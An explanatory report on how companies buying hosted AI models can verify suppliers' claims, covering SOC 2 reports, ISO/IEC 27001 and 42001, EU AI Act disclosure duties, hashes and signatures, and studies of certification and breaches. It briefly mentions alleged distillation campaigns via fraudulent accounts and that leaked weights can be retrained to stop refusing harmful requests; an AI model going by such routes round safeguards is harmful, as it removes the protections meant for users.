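# Assuring AI model suppliers to enterprise buyers without disclosing weights or training data

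## What must a buyer take on trust from an AI supplier?

A company that uses a large AI model often has no copy of it and instead pays for access through a supplier, the company that builds or hosts the model. The buyer's software sends text over the internet to the supplier's computers, which run the model and return an answer. The supplier keeps the weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves), the training data and control of the machines. The buyer sees a contract, some documentation and the answers. "Assurance" usually means evidence, mostly from third parties, that lets the buyer rely on the parts it cannot inspect.

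An insurer might use a hosted model to process motor claims. The model would read the claimant's account, the garage's estimate and sometimes a medical report, compare them with the policy and recommend a payment. In January 2026 Allianz announced that it was developing similar AI agents with Anthropic, the supplier of the Claude models, for work that includes motor and health claims, with employees taking over sensitive or very complex cases. The two companies also plan systems that log every decision with its rationale and data sources. Such a log is a good record of what the insurer's own software did, but the insurer can't use it to check whether the supplier kept a copy of the medical report or which set of weights produced the recommendation.

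Before signing, the insurer would want someone to check five claims:

1. The supplier protects the insurer's data. Claim files contain injuries, addresses and bank details, and they pass through the supplier's machines.
2. The supplier protects its own systems and weights. An intruder who can change the weights can change which claims the insurer pays.
3. The model scores as advertised on the tests in the supplier's sales material.
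4. The served model (the one that answers the insurer's requests) is the evaluated model (the one that somebody tested).
5. The training data was what the supplier says it was, for instance licensed text with no customer records in it.

Evidence for one of these claims rarely supports another. Data protection and system security depend on how an organisation behaves over time. A test score describes how one set of weights performed on one set of questions. The served model can stop matching the evaluated one whenever the supplier updates something, and claims about training data concern a past process that nobody can observe any more. So a supplier with excellent security may sell a mediocre model, and an accurate test score may belong to a model that the supplier has since retired.

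### Why suppliers withhold weights and data

Buyers could check much of what a supplier claims more easily if the supplier disclosed its model weights and training data, but it has reasons not to, and most of them are legitimate.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without paying the supplier, and the supplier can't recall a leaked file. Withholding the weights makes copying slower and less complete but doesn't prevent it, because a developer can still train a less capable model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic alleged that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This is one competitor's accusation against others, and Lichtenberg (2026), reporting it for Fortune, placed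 it in a long-running argument over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. If the campaigns happened as Anthropic describes, they worked through the ordinary interface, without access to the weights.

For the same reason, suppliers are wary of publishing detailed test results. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, note that a model's full set of test answers could help someone train a copycat, though they think the risk from benchmark answers is small. They also mention safety as a reason for keeping the largest language models closed. Someone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then run it where no supplier is monitoring for misuse.

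Disclosing training data raises other problems. Web text contains personal information, and handing it over would spread that information further. Rights holders have sued several large developers for training on copyrighted works, and a complete list of those works would help the plaintiffs. How a supplier chooses and filters its data is also a trade secret.

Suppliers disclose less than these reasons alone would lead one to expect, and the trend is not encouraging. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores large developers' openness each year, put the average at 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, with training data and training computation the most opaque areas. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because the 2025 edition added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Among the six companies scored in all three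 editions, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows Meta and OpenAI falling from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025, while AI21 and Anthropic rose to the top. Buyers who last assessed a supplier's openness two years ago should probably do so again.

From outside, the insurer can't tell a supplier with good reasons for secrecy from one with something to hide. Economists call this information asymmetry, where one side of a deal knows facts that affect its value and the other side can't find them out. It also hurts careful suppliers, because buyers who can't tell them from careless ones won't pay extra for care. A supplier that spent money on care then loses business to one that didn't.

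### What the insurer can test for itself

The insurer has one way to test the model itself, which is to ask it questions. An evaluation does this systematically, with a fixed set of inputs, a rule for marking the answers, and a score. For example, the insurer could run the model on 500 old claims that its staff have already settled and count how often the model agrees with their decisions. This is likely to be a better test of whether the model is good at motor claims than any published benchmark.

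It has statistical limits, though. If the model agrees with the staff on 475 of the 500 claims, the insurer has measured 95% agreement, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. Rare errors are harder to measure. If the model never puts one claimant's medical details into another claimant's letter in 500 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or about 600 letters in a year with 100,000 claims. Both estimates assume that next year's claims resemble the old ones.

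Checking the supplier's advertised score is a separate job. South and colleagues set the problem out formally. The supplier has a model *f* with private weights *W* and a test set of *N* questions *x*ᵢ with correct answers *y*ᵢ. It publishes some summary, such as the average error

(1/*N*) Σ |*y*ᵢ − *f*(*x*ᵢ, *W*)|

and the buyer gets a number. Nothing in the number ties it to *W*, or shows that anyone ran the calculation at all. A dishonest supplier can make it up. The insurer could repeat the whole benchmark through the interface, if it has the money and the questions, but evaluators often keep the questions private. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, treat this as a two-sided problem: the supplier won't show the evaluator the weights, and the evaluator won't show the supplier the test data, because a supplier who has seen the questions can train for them.

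A buyer must also trust that the supplier is running the model it advertised. South and colleagues point out that a high-performing model may cost more to run, which gives a supplier an incentive to advertise one model and serve a cheaper one. One cheaper substitute is the same model with its weights rounded to fewer digits. In Schnabl and colleagues' experiments, a small open model, Llama 3.1, scored 51.4% on a multiple-choice knowledge test after such rounding, against 58.9% for the version at higher precision. They disclosed the rounding, and part of the gap came from a difference in how much text the model could take in. The insurer might catch a drop of that size by repeating its 500-claim test, but it could not tell a fall from 95% to 93% from chance variation. A supplier can also serve the wrong model by accident, and Schnabl and colleagues list this among the mistakes that better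 checks would prevent.

A buyer can learn almost nothing about the remaining claims by querying the model through its interface. The model's answers don't reveal who can read the supplier's logs or whether an intruder has copied the weights. A buyer can be almost certain that a model was trained on a novel it recites, but can't rule out training on one it doesn't recite.

### Hashes, commitments and signatures

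Several of the proposals for closing this gap rest on a few cryptographic tools, and the tools are simpler than their reputation.

A hash function computes a short string, typically 64 characters long, from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string or construct two different files with the same string. The hash, written *H*(*W*) in South and colleagues' notation, therefore identifies the weights *W* without revealing them.

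Publishing *H*(*W*) commits the supplier to a specific set of weights. Suppose the supplier publishes the hash in January, and an evaluator records in February that the file it tested had this hash. If the supplier retrains the model in March, the new weights will have a different hash, so anyone who can compute it can tell that the new file isn't the one the evaluator tested.

The insurer can't compute the hash itself because it doesn't have the file. A published hash alone doesn't prove that the file exists, let alone that it produced the recommendation on a particular claim. To establish that, the hash has to be connected to the computation. A trusted inspector could do this, as could a secure enclave (a sealed-off part of a computer that reports which software it is running) or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs.

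A digital signature shows who made a statement. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the secret key to compute a signature for the message, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message. If a supplier signs the sentence "the model with this hash scored 91%", the insurer knows that the sentence came from the supplier and that nobody altered it, but the sentence can still be false. If the insurer discovers that it is false, the signature can help in a contract dispute because the supplier can't deny having made the statement.

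### What the law obliges a supplier to tell business customers

In the European Union, the main provision is Article 53 of the AI Act, which covers suppliers of general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other firms build into their own systems. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, a supplier gives the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, on request, documents that include the training and testing processes and the evaluation results. The supplier gives a less detailed set to "providers of AI systems" that intend to integrate the model.

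The second audience includes an insurer that builds its own claims system on the model, but apparently not one that buys a finished claims tool from a software company, since the text directs the information to the company that integrates the model.

Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum contents of the thinner set, which include the model's intended tasks, its architecture and number of parameters, its licence, the formats it accepts, and the type and provenance of its training data. The list has no item for evaluation results or security. The legal minimum therefore addresses only one of the insurer's five claims, the one about training data.

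The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Transparency Chapter (2025), a voluntary route to compliance, comes with a form that marks each item with its recipients. Here is how some of the items fall:

| Item on the form | Integrating business | Authorities, on request |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of data source (web crawling, user data, synthetic data and so on) | Yes | Yes |
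| General description of how the supplier cleaned and filtered the data | Yes | Yes |
| How the supplier obtained and selected the data | No | Yes |
| Measures to detect unsuitable sources or biases | No | Yes |
| Evidence of the model's authenticity | No | Yes |

The authenticity item is the part of the form that comes closest to identifying which model is being served, and the insurer doesn't receive it. Even the authorities may not learn much from it. The form's examples are a secure hash if the supplier distributes the model's files, and a web address if the supplier offers a service. A web address doesn't show which weights the service is running.

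The insurer has some grounds to ask for more than Annex XII lists, because the annex is only a minimum and Article 53 also requires information that gives integrators "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. Suppliers that signed the Code promise to answer requests for such further information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. The text doesn't settle whether this information includes test results. An insurer could argue that understanding a model's limitations requires seeing them, and the supplier could reply that Article 53 protects trade secrets and confidential business information.

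These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and suppliers of models already on the market have until 2027 to comply (Agence Europe, *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*). The Digital Omnibus, the amending law of July 2026, postponed obligations for many high-risk AI systems, but Article 53 remains in the amended Act, and the National Law Review warned companies against reading the law as a broad pause (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The European Commission has been able to enforce Article 53 since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can obtain access to models for evaluation and fine a supplier €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says it prefers to talk to suppliers first, so fines may be slow to come. An integrating business that thinks its supplier has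 broken the rules can report it through a dedicated channel (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

For now, an insurer may have to answer to its regulator for an AI model that it has no right to examine. Connecticut has proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, and insurers there would need mechanisms to halt unauthorised AI actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). In Britain, there have been calls for the financial regulator to consider regulating large language models themselves (Seers, 2026, *Financial Services' AI Dangers Highlighted by Regulator's Review*).

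### Five kinds of evidence

The insurer has to use contracts or third parties to get what the law doesn't provide. The documents it receives are of different kinds, even when a sales team groups them all under "trust".

An opinion is a professional's signed judgement, such as a SOC 2 audit report. For that report, an accountant examines a supplier's security controls and states a conclusion about them, and the insurer relies on the accountant's competence and independence. A certificate, such as one for the security standard ISO/IEC 27001, records an accredited body's decision that an organisation meets a published standard. It gives a yes or no and shows less of the reasoning than an opinion does. A security rating is a score that a rating company computes from what it can observe of the supplier's systems from outside, without needing the supplier's cooperation.

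An evaluation score is a measurement, made by running the model on a set of questions and counting the results. It is easier to dispute than an opinion because another person can repeat the measurement and compare, but only if they have the same access as the original tester.

A cryptographic proof is data that the insurer can check by calculation, without relying on the honesty of whoever produced it. It is the strongest of these and usually the narrowest. It might establish that weights with a particular hash gave particular answers to a set of questions, but the insurer would still have to work out whether those were the right questions to ask about a motor claim.

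## What do security audit reports and certificates examine?

An insurer that asks a model supplier for evidence about its security will probably get a SOC 2 report first. SOC (System and Organization Controls) examinations date from 2011 and follow standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The report gives an accountant's opinion on the supplier's controls (the routines it uses to reduce risks, such as closing a former employee's accounts) and lists the tests behind that opinion. There is no pass mark. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* points out that examiners never use the term "SOC 2 compliance", which suppliers like to advertise.

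Suppliers usually show these reports only to customers and likely customers, but two software companies have published theirs online. ContractPod Technologies' *Type 2 SOC 2 2024* (2025) covers an AI tool that reads contracts, and OneTrust's report covers a platform for privacy and compliance work. Neither company is a major model supplier, but their auditors followed the AICPA standards that govern any SOC 2 report.

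### From management's description to the auditor's opinion

The supplier's management first describes the system, which determines what the auditor examines. Management also chooses which of five categories the audit covers: security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system handles data completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy. ContractPod and OneTrust both chose security, availability and confidentiality. The AICPA publishes criteria for each category, and management lists the controls it believes meet them.

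The auditor judges whether the supplier's controls are sufficient to meet the criteria, so a supplier can't pass just by listing easy controls. But it can still keep parts of its operations out of the examination by defining the system narrowly. A-LIGN, the auditor of ContractPod Technologies, stated that it had examined only the criteria and controls management specified, not every part of the company's operations.

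The auditor then tests the controls, which can mean asking staff about a control, watching them carry it out, inspecting the records or repeating the control independently. A-LIGN watched an employee call ContractPod's anonymous hotline and inspected the background checks of a sample of new hires. Asking is the weakest method because the auditor takes the client's word, and the Journal of Accountancy warns that rushed reports may rely on it too heavily. The insurer can check for this itself because the report lists each control beside its test.

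For a control that runs many times a year, the auditor checks a sample. OneTrust's auditor, Schellman, checked whether 25 new employees had completed security training. Even if all 25 had, the true failure rate could still have been as high as about 11%. That figure assumes a random sample, but Schellman's methods included choosing items by judgement.

One of the 25 hadn't done the training. Schellman recorded this as an exception, meaning a case where the control didn't work as described. OneTrust replied that it had fixed a lapse in its enrolment process, but Schellman noted that it had not examined this reply. Schellman still concluded that the controls had operated effectively "in all material respects", which seems fair for one missed course, but someone who read only that opinion would not learn about the exception.

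A result can also mean that there was nothing to test. A-LIGN couldn't check whether ContractPod's staff acknowledge changes to the employee handbook, because the company made no changes that year. This hardly matters for a handbook, but it would matter more if a model supplier had never had to use its plan for responding to stolen weights.

In a Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on the description and on the design of the controls at a single date. A Type II report adds an opinion on whether the controls worked over a period, generally three to 12 months (Cohlmia, 2023, *How to Leverage ISO 27001 to Obtain a SOC 2 Report*). Suppose a supplier has a rule that departing staff lose access within a day. The insurer would learn from a Type I report that the rule exists and makes sense, and from a Type II report also whether the supplier followed it in the cases the auditor sampled.

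Even a Type II report goes out of date. OneTrust's covers the year to 30 September 2025, so in December 2026 it would not cover the previous fourteen months.

Under the AICPA's peer review programme, an accounting firm that signs SOC 2 reports must have an outside accountant review a sample of its work every three years, and the sample must include SOC 2 work. However, AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) states that the review gives no assurance about any individual report. The review also doesn't solve the problem that the supplier pays its own auditor.

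### Carve-outs and the buyer's own duties

Most software companies run their software on another company's computers. An auditor can leave that provider (a "subservice organisation") out of the examination, which is called a carve-out. Both published reports carve out Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. ContractPod Technologies lists the controls it expects Azure to have, including guards at the data centre and working backups. A-LIGN's opinion holds only if Azure has these controls, which A-LIGN didn't check.

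ContractPod's treatment of its model suppliers should interest the insurer more. The report lists OpenAI and Anthropic as software, alongside Office 365 and a PDF converter, and gives their purpose as "Large Language Model Services". Its section on outside providers sets out what ContractPod expects of Azure but not what it expects of OpenAI or Anthropic, although customers' contracts may well pass through their models. An insurer that buys a finished claims tool from a software company could easily be in the same position as those customers.

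The insurer would then need evidence from further down the chain, which it can sometimes get. Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* page provides Microsoft's report for Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft offers OpenAI's models, to readers who accept Microsoft's confidentiality terms. Model suppliers also have their own providers. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* (2026) includes Microsoft and Cloudflare among the firms that process customers' data, so the insurer should ask whether OpenAI's auditor examined those services or carved them out.

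The opinion may also depend on what the buyer does. ContractPod gives its customers nine duties, including reporting compromised accounts and reviewing what goes into and comes out of the system "for completeness and accuracy". The customer is therefore responsible for catching the mistake if the AI misreads a contract. OneTrust gives its customers no such duties, so the insurer can't assume that the list is standard.

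### Reading a report

Here is an extract from an invented SOC 2 Type II report on an invented supplier, Larkfield AI. Real reports spread these items over many pages.

The audit report on the Larkfield Model API covers security and confidentiality from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026. Larkfield runs its models on a cloud host's servers, and the audit did not include the host's services. Under one control, Larkfield removes a departing employee's access within one working day. The auditor inspected access records for a sample of 25 employees who left during the period and found that two had kept their access, for 19 and 34 days. Management responded that neither person used the account after leaving and that Larkfield has since automated the removal. In the auditor's opinion, the controls operated effectively throughout the period in all material respects.

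The insurer should start with the first line. If it plans to use a separate Larkfield product, such as a ready-made claims assistant, the report may not apply at all.

The seriousness of the exception depends on what the two accounts could reach, which the extract doesn't say. Access to stored claim files or the model's weights would be far more serious than access to a salesperson's calendar. The insurer should ask Larkfield for both people's roles and for the logs behind its claim that neither used the account, since the auditor may not have checked that claim. It should also ask how many people left that year. Two failures in 25 are consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 26%, so there may be other open accounts that the sample missed. Next year's report should show whether the automation worked.

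For the carve-out, the insurer needs the host's own report. The insurer should check that the report's dates overlap with those of Larkfield's report, and that the host's auditor examined the kind of server and the region that Larkfield uses. If Larkfield won't name the region, the host's report is of little use to the insurer.

### ISO/IEC 27001

Outside the United States, a buyer may be more familiar with ISO/IEC 27001, a security standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to find and address its security risks. The certificate does not list tests or exceptions.

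The company decides what the certificate covers. Under the text reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 27001 : 2022* (2023), the company sets the boundaries of its management system and the rules for which risks are acceptable. It then picks the controls it needs and compares them with a reference list in an annex to make sure it hasn't overlooked any.

The result is a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls with the reasons for including them, records whether the company has implemented each one, and justifies leaving out any control on the reference list. The insurer should ask for this as well as the certificate. The *Statement of Applicability* (2026) from Revenera, a software company, for example, is a long table with columns for controls in scope, controls out of scope and the justification.

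Certifiers audit in two stages. Cohlmia estimates that the first takes two to three days and the second one to two weeks for most organisations. The certificate then lasts three years, with a surveillance audit in each of the first two years and recertification before the third ends (Brand Compliance, *What is a certification cycle?*). The surveillance auditor follows up earlier failures to meet the standard and looks at the company's internal audits and management reviews (Amtivo, *The Three-Year Certification Cycle*).

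Some certifiers had been issuing one-year certificates instead of three-year ones, partly because a client might stop paying for surveillance audits but keep showing a three-year certificate. European Accreditation (2026), which coordinates Europe's accreditors, rejected the practice and said that certificates must show the three-year cycle. The certifiers' worry was still reasonable, because an unexpired certificate doesn't show that the supplier has kept up its audits. The insurer should therefore confirm with the certifier that the certificate is still valid.

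### The AI standards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. The organisation again sets its own scope and writes a statement of applicability, but the risks include harm to people outside the company. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024) requires the organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and societies, both in their intended use and under foreseeable misuse. For a claims model, this might include the effect of a wrongly refused payment on someone who needs a car to get to work.

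The standard also has controls for testing and training data. For testing, the organisation "shall define and document verification and validation measures" and the criteria for using them. The standard doesn't prescribe a particular test or minimum score. For data, the organisation must define a process for recording provenance, but the control doesn't require it to publish the records. The organisation can omit these controls if it can justify doing so.

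So a supplier could hold the certificate and sell a model that handles motor claims poorly. The standard applies to organisations of any size that build or use AI, so it could hardly set a score for all of them, and the omission isn't really a flaw. It is a problem only if a buyer treats the certificate as evidence of the model's performance.

A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the certifiers. ISO (2025) argues that auditors of AI management need specialised knowledge and clear rules, and the standard's contents list includes conflicts of interest, technical competence and audit length. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition, describes AI management certification as a new market. The rules date only from July 2025, so an insurer assessing an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should check when the audit took place and whether the certifier follows the new rules.

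### Which documents OpenAI and Anthropic hold

OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page lists a SOC 2 Type II examination of its API (which lets other companies' software use its models) and its business versions of ChatGPT. The examination covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. OpenAI also lists ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and a privacy certificate, ISO/IEC 27701. Anthropic lists SOC 2 Type I and Type II, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 for its commercial products. ISO/IEC 42001 is the only AI-specific certificate that either company lists, so for now it is the one a buyer is most likely to meet.

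Coverage differs by product. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table dated 28 July, shows which of eight enterprise products have SOC 2 Type II, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27701. Six of them, including the API, have all three, while ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence have two each. Presence is a managed service for voice and chat agents that deal with customers. An insurer might want something like this for its claims line, but shouldn't assume that the API's documents also cover Presence. Anthropic's list excludes the consumer versions of Claude, so nothing on it covers a medical report that a claims handler pastes into a personal account.

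OpenAI writes that the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR registry has "evaluated" its business products and API at Level 1. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024) describes Level 1 as a self-assessment, as does a badge on OpenAI's own page. This means OpenAI filled in a questionnaire about itself, which can be useful but isn't third-party evidence.

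### How far the documents cover the insurer's five claims

In the table below, "covers" means that an auditor examined evidence about the claim itself, within the scope the supplier chose. "Process only" means that the document concerns routines related to the claim but doesn't show that the claim is true.

| Claim | SOC 2 Type II | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects the insurer's data | Covers | Covers, without listing tests | Process only |
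| Protects its systems and weights | Covers systems in scope; weights may fall outside | Same, without listing tests | Process only |
| Model scores as advertised | Leaves out | Leaves out | Process only |
| Served model is the evaluated model | Process only | Process only | Process only |
| Training data is as described | Mostly leaves out | Leaves out | Process only |

Audit reports and certificates give the strongest evidence on the two security claims, although this doesn't establish that audited companies suffer fewer breaches. Even on these claims, coverage of the weights can be weak, because a supplier may train its models and store copies of the weights on different machines from those that serve customers. A report on "the API" might cover only the machines that serve customers, so the insurer should ask which machines were included.

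A SOC 2 report is less helpful on test scores than it sounds. Processing integrity is the SOC 2 category closest to the accuracy of the answers, and it is the only one missing from OpenAI's list. If OpenAI added it, the auditor would examine the controls around the processing, which is not the same as checking whether the model read a garage's estimate correctly.

Whether a supplier serves the model it advertises is a less clear-cut case, because auditors do test how a company manages changes. At OneTrust, Schellman sampled change records to see whether staff had documented, tested and approved each change before release, and inspected a tool that raises an alert when someone changes a file without permission. A model supplier that applied the same controls to its weights would be less likely to serve the wrong model by accident. But the controls are meant to stop unauthorised changes, so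 if management replaced the advertised model with a cheaper one and the change was documented, tested and approved, the auditor could still properly report "no exceptions noted".

SOC 2 can help with one narrow point about training data. OpenAI promises not to train on business customers' data by default. If management lists a control that enforces this, such as a filter that keeps customers' text out of the training set, an auditor can test it. The insurer would then have some evidence that its claim files stay out of the next model, but it would still not know where the rest of the training data came from.

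## Have audited and certified organisations been breached less often?

A loss of customer data at a company with a security certificate doesn't prove that the certificate was worthless.

Suppose 1,000 vendors sell software to insurers. 700 hold an audit report and each have a 4% chance of a breach per year, and the other 300 hold no report and each have an 8% chance. In an average year, 28 vendors with a report and 24 without one are breached. So more than half of the breached vendors (28 of 52) held a report, although in this example holding one halves the risk.

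The 54% of breached vendors that held a report means little unless it is compared with the share of all vendors that hold one, which is 70%. If reports made no difference, about 70% of breached vendors would hold one too. A list of breached companies doesn't include the share for all vendors, so nobody can tell from the list alone whether the reports helped.

The same gap can make a certificate look better than it is. PECB, a certification body, published *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014 2015*, and the title suggests that the standard deserves credit. By PECB's own figures, about 24,000 companies were certified in 2014, which is few compared with all the companies that hold personal data. If one large company in 20 held the certificate and it had no effect on breaches, a list of 20 breached companies would still include no certified ones more than a third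 of the time.

To find out whether certification helps, researchers need breach rates for certified organisations and for similar uncertified ones, but few studies have both.

### American hospitals and "meaningful use"

Some of the most careful work is on US hospitals. A federal programme encouraged them to adopt electronic health records and protect the data in them. Hospitals could declare that they had reached the programme's "meaningful use" standards, which came in stages. Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, tested whether hospitals that declared they had reached Stage 1 went on to have fewer breaches.

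A plain comparison with the other hospitals would have been unfair, since hospitals that made the declaration might have been larger or richer to begin with. Kwon and Johnson therefore combined two methods. In propensity score matching, researchers estimate from a hospital's characteristics how likely it was to make the declaration. They then compare hospitals that made it with hospitals that were about equally likely to but didn't. The other method, difference-in-differences, compares how much the two groups changed:

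effect = (declaring hospitals after − before) − (matched hospitals after − before)

Suppose, for illustration, that breaches fell from 6 to 4 per 100 hospitals in the declaring group and from 6 to 5 in the matched group. The estimated effect is one breach fewer per 100 hospitals, because the other one would probably have been avoided anyway, judging by the matched group. This estimate is valid only if breach rates in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. A hospital that had just hired a good security chief might both make the declaration and have fewer breaches, and matching can't correct for that unless the researchers have data on such hires.

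Kwon and Johnson found that hospitals that made the declaration had fewer external breaches in the short term but no further improvement the following year. Accidental breaches by insiders rose at first and eventually fell. They found no link between the declaration and malicious breaches by insiders, such as an employee stealing records.

The early rise in accidents may have come from the new record systems. Kim and Kwon (2019), in *How Do EHRs and a Meaningful Use Initiative Affect Breaches*, estimated that adopting electronic health records made a breach about three times as likely, mostly through accidents. They also found that pursuing meaningful use, as distinct from declaring it, had no significant effect on the total number of breaches but raised the risk of an accidental one about 1.8 times. The risks grew more at larger hospitals. Staff make mistakes while learning a new system,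 and a digital mistake can expose many more records than a misplaced paper file. Hospitals preparing to meet a standard may also have started to notice accidents they had previously missed.

An insurer should be careful about applying these findings to SOC 2 reports. The hospitals vouched for themselves, whereas an accountant tests the controls behind a SOC 2 report. An outside test might catch failures that a hospital would overlook or prefer not to mention, so SOC 2 could do more good than the hospitals' declarations did. But the hospital programme was largely about using electronic records, so hospitals were changing their technology while they worked on their security. A software company getting its first SOC 2 report may not be making comparable changes. The study is therefore better evidence about what happens when organisations work towards a standard than about what an auditor adds.

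Organisations with less mature security may gain the most from compliance. An earlier study of 243 hospitals, *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), separated hospitals with mature security operations from those without. It used simultaneous equations to estimate influence in both directions, because compliance can change the chance of a breach and a breach can change how compliant a hospital thinks it is. Compliance significantly improved actual security in the less mature hospitals but had no effect on it in the mature ones, although breaches did hurt compliance there.

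If the same pattern holds outside hospitals, an insurer could expect a certificate to make more difference at a small company selling a claims tool than at a large AI supplier with an established security team. That is far from certain, because the study measured compliance as the hospitals perceived it.

Buying security products doesn't seem to be enough either. Corey Angst of the University of Notre Dame and three colleagues studied breaches from 2005 to 2013 at nearly every US hospital, between 4,000 and almost 6,000 depending on the year. According to Security Magazine's *Greater Hospital IT Security Doesn't Mean Fewer Cyberattacks* (2018), they found that hospitals using more security systems did not have fewer breaches overall. Adopting security practices helped only when hospitals did so substantively rather than mostly for show, and it took time because staff had to change how they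 worked.

Both kinds of hospital could truthfully tick a box saying they had the system, so that answer wouldn't help a buyer tell them apart. In principle, a Type II report should distinguish them better than a checklist, because the auditor looks for records of people using the control.

### When the wrong firms apply

A certificate can also mislead buyers if the firms that most need to look trustworthy are the most eager to get one. Economists call this adverse selection. Insurers worry about it too, because the people who expect to claim are the most eager to buy.

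Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested for adverse selection among sites certified by TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of website privacy seals. A site could pay for the seal and display it on its registration or checkout page. Edelman checked which of roughly half a million popular sites had the seal and compared the results with safety data from SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software entered a different email address in each web form to measure the junk mail that followed, and installed the programs a site offered on a separate virtual computer to scan for spyware.

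SiteAdvisor marked 50 of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal as untrustworthy (5.4%), compared with 13,148 of the 528,457 sites without one (2.5%). Sites with the seal were therefore more than twice as likely to be marked untrustworthy. The pattern held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and whether its address ended in .com or .org. It also held among sites that offered downloads or email forms, which answers the objection that simple sites have fewer ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

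Edelman also worked out when a seal should raise a user's confidence. Write *t* for "the site is trustworthy" and *s* for "the site has the seal". By Bayes' rule, seeing the seal should raise the user's estimate of *t* only if

P(*s* | *t*) > P(*s* | not *t*)

For a seal to count in a site's favour, trustworthy sites must be more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal failed this test, but the 1,000 vendors' audit reports pass the equivalent one. Of the 948 vendors that had no breach, 672 (71%) held a report, compared with 54% of the 52 breached vendors. A report therefore counts in a vendor's favour, even though most of the breached vendors held one.

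Edelman argues that this happened because the seal was easy to get and hard to lose. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' assessments of themselves, was paid by the sites it certified and had reportedly revoked only two seals in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Users should eventually learn to ignore such a seal, and sites should then stop paying for it. But if users learn slowly, or some never learn, dubious sites can profit for years from the reputation that early members built. Changes in TRUSTe's membership are consistent with this, since none of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later data, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman had no safety data from the 1990s, so this comparison assumes that sites' behaviour hadn't changed.

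In its reply to a draft of the study, TRUSTe (2006) wrote that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. It also objected to the use of SiteAdvisor to judge sites, arguing that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy. Of four sites that Edelman had singled out, TRUSTe said two had left the programme, one had never been certified and was on the member list because of a database error, and the fourth would have to submit its software to a new programme.

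Edelman, in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, answered that one of the departed sites had held its seal for more than 13 months and the other for at least eight, and that both had bad practices throughout. The objection to using SiteAdvisor's tests as the measure is stronger. TRUSTe's rules covered privacy policies and didn't limit how much email a site sent or what its downloads did, so a site could keep every rule and still fail the tests. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. Still, ordinary users took the seal as a general sign of good practice, and sites with the seal were more likely to fail the tests than sites without it.

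BBBOnLine, a competing seal, did better. It required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 (1%) of the 287 sites with its privacy seal were untrustworthy. Three sites are too few to prove much, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Among sites with downloads or email forms, the estimate was in the opposite direction. BBBOnLine also had a backlog of applicants under its stricter checks, and it later closed the programme to new ones.

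None of these studies concerns AI suppliers, and spam isn't a data breach. But the insurer can still ask whether a careless company could have obtained any badge on a supplier's website just as easily. A careless company could get a self-assessment, such as OpenAI's Level 1 listing in the STAR registry, almost as easily as a careful one. It would find a Type II report harder to get, provided the auditor does the tests.

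### SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and PCI DSS

There seems to be no sound published study comparing the breach rates of companies with and without a SOC 2 report. The available research is mostly about who buys these audits and what they cost.

In *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits*, Schoenfeld collected SOC reports for S&P 500 companies and found that about 29% had a SOC audit. Companies that managed data for other companies were more likely to have one. The audits were associated with about $900,000 a year in extra audit-related fees, and Alphabet paid $6.2 million for its SOC audits in 2018.

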